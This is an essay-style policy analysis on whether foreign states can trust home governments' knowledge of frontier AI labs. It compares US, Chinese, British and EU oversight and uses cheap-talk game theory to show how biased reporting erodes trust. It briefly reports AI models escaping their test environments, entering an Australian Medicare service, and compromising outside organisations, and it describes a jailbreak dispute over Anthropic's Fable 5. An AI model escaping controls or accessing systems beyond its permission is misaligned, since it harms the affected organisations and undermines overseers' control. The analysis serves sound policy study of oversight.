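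Reports differ over how far the final version was scaled back. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, presents it as a retreat, whereas the editor's note to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. Both descriptions are fair, because the main change was to the maximum number of days of access. The draft had allowed up to 90, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

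A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains the cut from 90 days to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials worried about regulation. The law firm Jones Walker complains that the government still lacks "the ability to say no", and takes the cut as evidence that nobody expected the review to do much for safety. That inference is too quick, because people do compromise over things they value. Thirty days is also enough to learn a fair amount, since the British and American testers published their hacking results for Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot presented it.

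The government's lack of power to say no is a serious gap in regulation, but it limits officials' knowledge less than a company's ability to refuse examination does. Officials see only what a company agrees to show them. Even when a company agrees to be examined, the order leaves unclear whether the government keeps its access after the 30 days, according to Just Security, an online law journal.

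The government also relies on the labs' goodwill to learn about incidents. In October 2026 the testing centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on what to do when AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break through their operators' controls. This would presumably cover OpenAI's escaped models. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), lists ten practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. All ten are voluntary, as is the safety accord that the companies made with Trump in September.

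The US federal government used to require more reporting from labs. In an October 2023 order, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report regularly on their work. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. CNAS notes that the Act's authorisation lapsed on 30 September 2025 and that Congress had not renewed it a month later. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office.

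Employees could fill some of the gaps if they felt able to speak to the government. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI staff told the Securities and Exchange Commission that their contracts required them to notify the company when they communicated with government regulators. OpenAI released former employees from such terms after a public outcry. In May 2025, two members of Congress introduced a bill to protect people who report serious AI dangers, but CNAS found that it had not advanced by November.

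### Whether anyone can check it

A government with full access to a model still needs people who know how to evaluate it. When a model fails a hacking test, it may be incapable of the task, the testers may have given it poor tools, or the question may have contained a mistake. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out which. A model can also pass a test by brute force, without having the skill the test was meant to measure.

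The US centre has little money for this. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP's figure for the 2026 financial year is about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the White House's 2025 action plan assigns to it. The president requested $27 million for the centre in his 2027 budget.

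IFP wants Congress to spend more, and its estimate covers much besides testing, such as shaping international standards. But few people dispute that the centre should get more money. Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase its funding. Companies rarely lobby for a better-funded examiner, and OpenAI's request suggests that the labs don't consider the centre very formidable at present.

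The government hasn't given a clear public figure for the centre's staff, but its budget allows a rough estimate. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 specialists and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing. IFP assumes salaries at the top of the normal federal scale, so the centre could employ more people by paying them less, but the right ones would be harder to hire. CNAS found that the best-paid post in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares, for a post on its evaluation team. Testing a frontier model takes largely the same skills as building one, so the government is competing with the labs for the same people.

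Suppose 40 specialists have to cover five American companies and the leading Chinese ones. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers released six models in a recent three-month period, and they doubt that the centre could review every model that might arrive in a 90-day window. A small team could still do excellent work on one or two questions. But it could hardly follow everything that several thousand lab employees were learning, so much of what it knew would come from the companies' own accounts.

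The methods are unsettled too. In late November 2026 the centre asked for comments, open until February 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task, such as making a weapon, with an AI system's help than without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Publishing a method for criticism is how a testing body improves, but when an official says a model provides little uplift, specialists may still be arguing about how that uplift was measured.

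### Whether it reaches the people who decide

The Commerce Department has to pass test results to the White House, and turnover at the top of the centre has made that channel unstable. In April 2026 the centre's new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, lost the post after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, while still running NIST.

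In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an unnamed White House official, who told the news site The Information that the move was planned because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

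If the US government's operative members on AI, in Lackey's sense, are a handful of people around the president, then a centre that reports to them is better placed to inform them than one that sends memos up through another department. Some of the people the Associated Press describes take this view and think the centre might also get more money. Others fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Both could be right, because moving testers closer to politicians makes it easier for the results to reach a decision and for the politicians to influence the results.

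The case of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed governments in April 2026, shows what happens when a government has no dependable way to learn what its labs know. According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

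The same episode is also the best evidence that lab knowledge does affect American policy. Mythos changed minds in an administration that had been hostile to AI regulation, and the June order followed within two months. But Anthropic had announced the model's abilities publicly, and British or Kenyan ministers could have read the announcement the same day. The episode is therefore weak evidence that officials in Washington knew more than officials elsewhere.

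Other governments have also been receiving fewer of the centre's findings. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its results from frontier models. Budd (2026) supported giving the NSA a role but asked them to allow publication where possible. The Associated Press overstated the change in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's online list of the centre's news includes assessments of Chinese models released in June, July and August 2026, and the two guidance documents from the autumn. It includes no comparable recent report on an American model, so the centre tells other countries most about the models to which it has no special access.

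NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's duties. An outside state that asks the centre whether an American model is safe is therefore asking a body whose job is partly to limit how that state regulates such models.

### China

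Chinese officials have broader legal powers to get information from AI companies than any federal rule gives American officials. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been subject to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect providers, who must explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works, and give technical help on request.

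The Measures exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover an unreleased model inside Moonshot or DeepSeek, which is what a foreign government would most like to hear about. The state can get information about such models in other ways. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and a company would be unwise to refuse a request, but this power is useful only if officials know what to request.

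The filing system also directs officials' attention mainly to risks from a model's outputs. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks for the security assessments, most of them of this kind, including political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A regulator could become very good at predicting whether a chatbot will discuss Tiananmen Square without learning whether the same model can attack a power grid.

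Expertise on the second question is mainly in institutes with state backing. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also tested models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. In February 2025 several such bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is more a network than a testing institute with its own laboratory. These institutes probably understand the models well, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether they see the companies' unreleased models and how often their findings reach the leadership.

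The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway were supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. These measures keep knowledge in the country and give the state some account of what its researchers say abroad, but they don't teach officials what the researchers know. If anything, a government that worries about losing this knowledge has recognised that its experts hold it.

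China passes the first part of the test more clearly than the United States does, at least for public services. There is too little evidence to say whether it passes the parts on checking and use, and an outside state would be guessing if it assumed that Beijing understood its labs because it could give them orders. The home advantage is small for many Chinese models, because when a company publishes a model's weights, as Z.ai did with two models in the summer of 2026, any government with enough computers and skilled staff can examine the model.

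### Two governments with less to host and more to spend

A government's knowledge of AI labs does not seem to depend mainly on hosting them. Britain and the European Union both compare well with the United States on capacity, and the EU also does on legal access, even though Britain has the headquarters of only one leading company, Google DeepMind, and the EU is an outside party to all the American and Chinese labs.

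The British AI Security Institute was due to receive $88 million for the 2026 financial year, according to CNAS, after an initial $134 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. The institute has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. Labs agree to let it test frontier models, including American ones, before release, but it has no legal right to demand them. Even so, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider the British government's role in testing more institutionalised than the American one in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

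The EU's AI Office started with $54.2 million and had more than 100 experts by late 2025, although CNAS doesn't say how many of them test models. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that intends to sell a very large model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing a threshold of training computation or learning that it will, which can happen during training. The company must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and conduct its own evaluations, with access to the source code if necessary, and can impose fines from August 2026. An American lab that sells in Europe may therefore have to tell the Commission about a model that it doesn't have to disclose to the US government.

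| | United States | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Home state | Home state | Outside state for most labs; arguably home to Google DeepMind | Outside party for American and Chinese labs |
| Main body | Testing centre within NIST | Cyberspace Administration, with state-backed institutes | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
| Money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan | No comparable figure | $88 million for 2026 | $54.2 million to begin operations |
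| Staff | No clear public figure; the budget suggests a few dozen specialists | No comparable figure | More than 100 technical staff | More than 100 experts |
| Access before release | Voluntary, through agreements with five companies | Unclear | Voluntary, through agreements | Compulsory notification of very large models meant for sale in the EU |
| Power to compel information | No general federal duty to report | Broad for public services; research exempt | None specific to frontier models | Documents, evaluations and incident reports, backed by fines |

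The sums are not strictly comparable. Britain's funding continues from year to year, while the EU's was a one-off. The European legal powers are also newer than the American agreements, and a right to inspect source code is of little use until someone competent exercises it. The American column leaves out the most, because other parts of the US government also work on AI, including the NSA, whose spending is secret.

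Even with these allowances, the comparison weakens premise 2. Money, staff and legal rights seem to matter more than where a lab is located, and a government can acquire all three without hosting one. Britain's institute, for example, built up its access to American labs from abroad. Location has some influence, because American officials can easily meet and recruit lab staff, and a company probably finds it harder to refuse its own government than a foreign one. But a government needs the right staff to use these advantages.

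### What governments know that labs do not

The best reply on behalf of the home state is that a government doesn't need to learn everything from its labs, because it has knowledge of its own. It knows how nuclear weapons work, what foreign hackers are planning and which weaknesses its spies have found in widely used software. Lab staff mostly lack this knowledge, and in some cases it would be a crime to give it to them.

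A government may know something important about a company's model that nobody at the company knows. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. If a model answers a question about bomb design, the company's engineers can see that the answer is fluent and detailed. They can't tell whether it is right, because the correct answer is secret, but a government weapons scientist can.

The US government and Anthropic have put this into practice. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes Anthropic's work since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. The agency's experts tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about power stations or medicine. They kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed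 them to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used it to build an automatic filter, which sorted about 96 per cent of conversations correctly in early tests.

The agency could not have built the filter into Anthropic's products, and Anthropic didn't know which signs to look for. The testing centre's agreements make similar work possible elsewhere by letting specialists from several agencies examine models in classified settings. The NSA's benchmarks presumably draw on what it knows about real attacks. In these areas, Washington probably understands some of the dangers of frontier models better than the labs do.

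This is a good reason for Kenya to take an American warning about nuclear or cyber risks very seriously. But it is a poor defence of premise 2, because most of the additional knowledge comes from weapons programmes and intelligence agencies, which the United States would still have if every frontier lab moved to Canada. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons scientists, who could check a model's answers about bomb design if they had access to it, whereas a home state without a weapons programme could not.

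Secrecy also limits how far other governments can rely on this knowledge. If the NSA decides that a model falls below its threshold, they cannot see the benchmark, and the agency can't fully explain the decision without revealing what it was protecting. Secrecy matters less for a warning, since a government can take precautions without knowing every detail. But to rely on a reassurance, which is already less credible than a warning, Kenya would have to accept that a secret test was well designed and that the result was good.

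Classified knowledge also doesn't help much with the questions on which the labs are furthest ahead. Knowing how to build a warhead doesn't help an official explain why OpenAI's models left their test environment, judge whether the company's repair will hold, or predict what its next model will be able to do. To answer those questions, the US government depends on what the company chooses to disclose and on a few dozen people who can judge whether the disclosures make sense.

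## How much is lost when lab knowledge reaches other states through a government?

Even if American officials knew everything that OpenAI and Anthropic know, Kenya would still have to hear it from those officials, who might misunderstand it, leave parts out or slant it in America's favour. Premise 3 rules this out by assuming that the home government reports faithfully, but even modest departures from faithful reporting can do a lot of damage. If a government suppresses two in five of a lab's bad results, for instance, its reassurances can become almost four times as risky to rely on as the lab's own.

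### Trust along a chain

*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison 1997) argues against inferring that if A trusts B, and B trusts C, then A can trust C. The paper is about public-key cryptography, where a computer may accept a stranger's identity because a third party vouches for it. It objects that the inference lets B add to the things A relies on without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. If Washington stopped running its own AI safety tests and started accepting OpenAI's, Kenya's trust in Washington would come to include trust in OpenAI's tests, without Kenya's consent.

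People don't usually treat trust as transitive. A woman may trust her brother with her house keys, and he may trust his flatmate with his own, but she hasn't agreed to let the flatmate into her house. The US government's reasons for trusting OpenAI may not apply to Kenya either. American officials can punish the company if it lies to them, which Kenya mostly can't. Those officials may also trust it only to look after American interests, which gives Kenya little reason to trust it where the two countries' interests differ.

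In a later paper, *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) pointed out that people in computer security use trust as a substitute for knowing for certain, so the less of it they need, the better. He called involuntary transitivity corrosive because it hides risks from the people who bear them. This seems a sensible attitude for an outside state, but it doesn't mean that second-hand reports are worthless. Kenya needs some idea of how much a report is still worth by the time it arrives.

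### What happens to a verdict on the way

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss arises. Of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous, so the chance of danger is 30 per cent before any testing. The lab judges nine in ten models of each kind correctly, so it calls 630 of the 700 harmless models safe, but also 30 of the 300 dangerous ones. If Kenya hears "safe" directly from the lab, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 30 in 660, or about 4.5 per cent.

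Now suppose Kenya receives the lab's verdicts through a government that wants the lab's models to sell abroad. The government changes 40 per cent of the "dangerous" verdicts to "safe" and passes on the rest unchanged. It therefore changes 136 of the lab's 340 "dangerous" verdicts, and 108 of those 136 concern models that really are dangerous. Kenya is now told that 796 models are safe, but 138 of them, or 17 per cent, are dangerous.

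This government's warnings are as reliable as the lab's, because it never calls a model dangerous unless the lab did. After a warning from either one, the chance that the model is dangerous is 79 per cent.

Other governments may gain when foreigners hold back, for example if a rival country slows its own training, or if their own companies use a powerful model while foreign competitors hesitate. Suppose such a government changes 40 per cent of the lab's "safe" verdicts to "dangerous". Its reassurances are then as reliable as the lab's, but only 282 of its 604 warnings, or 47 per cent, are about dangerous models.

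| Who reports to the outside state | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | 4.5% | 79% |
| A government that turns 40% of "dangerous" verdicts into "safe" | 17% | 79% |
| A government that turns 40% of "safe" verdicts into "dangerous" | 4.5% | 47% |
| A government that is equally likely to have either bias | 13% | 55% |
| An honest government that gets 10% of all verdicts the wrong way round | 8.6% | 66% |

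Faithful reporting takes competence as well as honesty. In the last row, the government is unbiased but misreports one verdict in ten by mistake, which nearly doubles the risk that remains after it gives a reassurance.

The size of the loss depends on how much risk Kenya accepts. If it admits a model only when the chance of danger is below 10 per cent, it will accept a "safe" verdict from the lab but not from the government. It then turns away 630 harmless models that it would have admitted on the lab's verdict, and American companies lose the sales their government was trying to protect. If Kenya's limit is 20 per cent, it admits all 796 models, including 108 dangerous ones that the lab would have warned it about. At the stricter limit, the government could suppress only about 15 per cent of the bad verdicts before Kenya stopped accepting its "safe" verdicts.

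The example assumes that the lab passes on its engineers' verdicts faithfully, but the lab has products to sell and may suppress some of them too. Suppose its managers suppress 40 per cent of the engineers' "dangerous" verdicts, and the government suppresses 40 per cent of the rest. When Kenya is told "safe", the chance of danger is then 23 per cent, not much lower than the 30 per cent it started with.

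On the other hand, a government can improve a report by doing its own testing. Suppose its testers are as accurate as the lab's and make their mistakes independently, and the government reports "safe" only when both groups find the model safe. The chance of danger then falls to about 0.5 per cent. This is the best case for listening to the US government instead of OpenAI, but it requires testers who don't depend on the company's account of its model, and the American testing centre has few specialists to spare.

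### When both sides know about the bias

These imaginary governments misreport at a fixed rate, whoever is listening. A real government would consider how Kenya would react, and Kenya would allow for that. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this situation. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the message is free to send and the receiver can't check it.

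Suppose a model's safety is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Kenya wants its rules to match the true score, while the American government wants Kenya to treat each model as 5 points safer than it is. Even this small disagreement would prevent Kenya from getting exact scores it could trust. If Kenya believed the reported scores, American officials would add 5 points to each one. Kenya would learn to subtract 5, the officials would add more, and before long Kenya could learn nothing from the numbers.

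Vaguer reports can survive. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in effect divides the scale into bands and reports only which band the truth lies in. In their standard example, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what the receiver does and what that side wanted. The largest possible number of distinct messages is then the smallest whole number that is at least

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)

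where b is the gap between what the two sides want, as a share of the whole scale. Here b is 0.05, so the square root is √41, or about 6.4, and the expression comes to about 2.7. Three messages survive.

The bands run from 0 to 13, from 13 to 47 and from 47 to 100. When Kenya hears which band a model is in, it acts as if the score were in the middle of the band, at about 7, 30 or 73. Suppose a model scores 40 and American officials would like Kenya to act as if it scored 45. They truthfully report the middle band, because Kenya will then act as if the score were 30, which is closer to 45 than the 73 it would assume if they reported the top band.

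The bands are narrowest at the dangerous end, so officials can tell Kenya fairly precisely that a model is very dangerous, but the most reassuring message they can send covers everything above 47. The two governments are only 5 points apart, but Kenya's typical error is about 13 points, compared with 29 if it had no report at all. If the governments were 25 points or more apart, only one message would be left, and Kenya would learn nothing from it.

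*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that reports of this kind can be stable, but the theorem itself was right. The bigger worry about applying it is that Kenya has to know the size and direction of the American bias. Three is also only the maximum number of messages that can survive. It is also stable for Kenya to ignore everything it hears, because officials then have no reason to choose their words carefully.

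### More links in the chain

A test result may pass from an engineer to a manager, then to a testing centre, the White House and a foreign ministry. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends the analysis to chains like this one, in which every intermediary may want to influence what the final receiver does. It first considers pure strategies, where a person with the same information always sends the same message. In that case, intermediaries can't improve on what the original sender would have told the receiver directly. Their order makes no difference either, so it wouldn't help to move the most biased official from the end of the chain to the beginning.

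If OpenAI's claims are too biased for Kenya to rely on, then the Commerce Department won't make them more reliable by repeating them. But the intermediaries in this theoretical model know only what they are told, so the result doesn't apply to a government that runs its own tests on the AI.

The result also fails for mixed strategies, where people partly randomise what they say. If an intermediary sometimes garbles messages, the receiver responds less strongly to them. The original sender then gains less from exaggerating, and may reveal enough extra information to outweigh what the garbling destroys. It would be hard for Kenya to base its foreign policy on this exception, because it would have to rely on American officials to garble messages by the right amount.

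A related model, *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, considers a sender who must persuade each intermediary before reaching the receiver. One natural strategy is to target whoever in the hierarchy is hardest to persuade. A lab using this strategy would design its evidence for the most sceptical official in Washington, whose worries might be quite different from Kenya's.

### Claims that outsiders can check

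Much of this pessimism depends on the receiver being unable to check what it hears. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach in which senders can withhold information but can't lie, which goes back to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom.

Under those conditions, other states can learn from a government's silence. A government with an excellent test result would show it to everyone. Kenya would infer from silence that the result was less than excellent, so a government with a merely good result would have a reason to show it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower result, until only the worst results stay hidden and everyone can guess what they are.

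This breaks down if the government might not have the result. In the example of the 1,000 models, if American officials can show Kenya a genuine "safe" verdict from the lab but can't forge one, the chance of danger when they show it is again 4.5 per cent. If Kenya knows that the officials always have the lab's verdict, their silence means that the verdict was "dangerous", and the chance is 79 per cent. But if they have it only half the time, they may be silent because they don't know the verdict, and the chance is about 43 per cent. The doubts about premise 2 therefore make premise 3 harder to defend, because a government that plausibly doesn't know what its labs know has an excuse for saying nothing.

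Only some claims about AI models can be checked. An engineer can confirm that a model found a particular software flaw, but it is much harder to confirm that the model found no others, or that an escaped model left no copies behind. Kartik's own paper deals with the middle ground, where lying is possible but has some downside for the liar. Most diplomacy probably falls in this middle ground, since governments are sometimes caught lying.

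### The channel between Washington and Beijing

All of these problems could affect the September 2026 deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but didn't formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed the alert system. The two sides kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

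Six days later, after the leaders' summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' wording, which is almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence".

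Bessent leads for the United States. In *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a senior official calls Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, "the point guys on China". Bessent's Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, is in charge of economic policy. Both men are close enough to their leaders that any message they receive will probably get used. But they are economic officials, so somebody will have to explain to them what a model did and why it matters. Neither government has said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

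It is also unclear what each side would disclose. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. A government can share such general methods without revealing anything about a particular model. Bessent also said the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary didn't mention the work on testing or human control. The public statements that EconoTimes examined don't define a reportable incident or specify what either government should do after an alert.

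Neither government's announcement requires labs to report incidents to their own government first. American labs have no general federal duty to do so, and the Chinese rules on public AI services exempt models that are still in research. Lim and Kok note that the plan lacks private-sector involvement. For now, officials can use the channel to share only what they happen to have found out.

Sometimes the lab doesn't know about an incident either. Anthropic found out only later that its models had compromised three other organisations in July 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). A duty to report wouldn't have helped until the company noticed. The country with the most at stake also may not be included in the channel between governments. OpenAI has said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models got into non-public parts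 of an Australian Medicare statistics service. A channel between the US and China would not have alerted the Australian government.

Beijing also has reason to suspect both kinds of bias. A government that reports an accident reveals something about its labs' abilities and weaknesses, so it may play the accident down. But it may also exaggerate if an alarming report could persuade its rival to slow down. Curi and Caputo report that in September China's foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow development and warned against "fear-mongering", so it seemed to suspect exaggeration. American officials are suspicious too. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models, probably with their government's knowledge, which China denied. When a listener can't tell which way a report is biased, as in the fourth row of the table, both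 warnings and reassurances lose some of their value.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only that the two countries recognise their shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first. This is surely right for some messages. If an escaped American model got into a Chinese power company's network, both governments would want Beijing to know that it wasn't an American attack. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the gap between what the two sides want would be close to zero.

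But a government that really had attacked would send the same message. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for incidents. An assurance alone wouldn't settle the matter. Computer logs tracing the model's route out of its test environment might settle it, but the lab would have them, and Beijing could also use them to learn how to break into the lab's systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details.

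Officials in the other state also have to answer when the lab's home government calls. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue, and the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange due that month. Trump told NBC afterwards that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules.

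Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. His account of the meeting in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. None of these reports mentions a decision about who would staff the channel or which incidents would count.

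The military pledge could be valuable if both sides keep it, but each side has little way to check that the other does. A Chinese general can't see whether an American officer thought about a target or just clicked to approve it, and the American officer can't see into Chinese command centres either. A promise to send notice within a day of a lab discovering a serious incident would be easier to check, at least in part, because victims sometimes find out for themselves. If Hugging Face knew about a break-in and Beijing had heard nothing from Washington, Beijing would have reason to rely less on the next American reassurance.

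## What happens to the claim when a lab and its home government disagree?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model it considered safe enough for the general public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using it. A Kenyan official who deferred to the United States, on the grounds that American labs know the most about frontier AI, would have had to choose between the lab that built the model and the government that claimed to speak for American expertise.

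The five-premise argument doesn't allow for a choice between deferring to a lab and deferring to its home government, because it assumes the government passes on what its labs know. But governments also reach their own conclusions, and labs sometimes think those conclusions are wrong. How far a government can speak for a lab during a disagreement depends largely on how much of the lab's work it could see beforehand.

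### Four ways of dealing with a lab

If a government leaves companies to police themselves, its officials know only what the companies have promised and chosen to publish. That is roughly what anyone abroad can read on the companies' websites, so the government can't speak for the labs' private knowledge.

Under voluntary cooperation, companies let officials test models or read internal results, and can stop when they like. America's testing agreements work this way, and so does the review that Trump's order of 2 June created. The government can vouch for what its own testers have examined. But a company has the most reason to withhold information when it expects officials to disagree with it, so the government's information may get worse just as a dispute begins. Outsiders may not know what a review involves. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates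 of AI regulation asked Trump on 9 September to publish the still-confidential framework for the new reviews.

Binding oversight gives officials a legal right to information and usually the power to stop a release. The EU's AI Act is the main example. In the United States, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers. A regulator with such powers can report things that a company would rather hide, and it keeps its access when the two disagree. Of the four arrangements, this one gives other states the best reason to listen to the government about a lab. But they would be relying on an inspector, whose conclusions may differ from those of the lab's engineers.

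If the state owns a lab or directs its work, the lab's experts in effect work for the state, as scientists did in the first atomic weapons programme. Premise 2 is then close to true, but premise 3 is no better supported, because an owner has more to hide. The Soviet government owned its nuclear reactors and acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. An expert who disagrees with the official account also has fewer ways to tell anyone abroad.

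The United States moved between these arrangements several times in 2026. It began June with voluntary review. Ten days later it used export law to stop a model, although it had no general right to inspect models. By the end of September, the president was praising self-policing.

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It put much stronger safeguards on Fable before offering it to everyone, and the dispute was about whether those safeguards worked.

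Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable into giving information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were meant to block (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent at the Treasury. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

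At about 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national in any country, including its own employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

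The letter cited national security without giving details. White House adviser David Sacks gave a fuller explanation over the weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks thought the jailbreak serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon".

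Anthropic gave a very different account of the same finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. The company said that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It doubted that anyone could currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no company could release a new model. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

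The Commerce Department didn't have to establish the technical facts before acting. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it had probably used a procedure that lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public comment. Bloomberg confirmed this four days later when it published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied its order to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether someone who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. These are questions for American courts, but they matter abroad because a government that has to justify its decision to a court leaves a record other governments can read.

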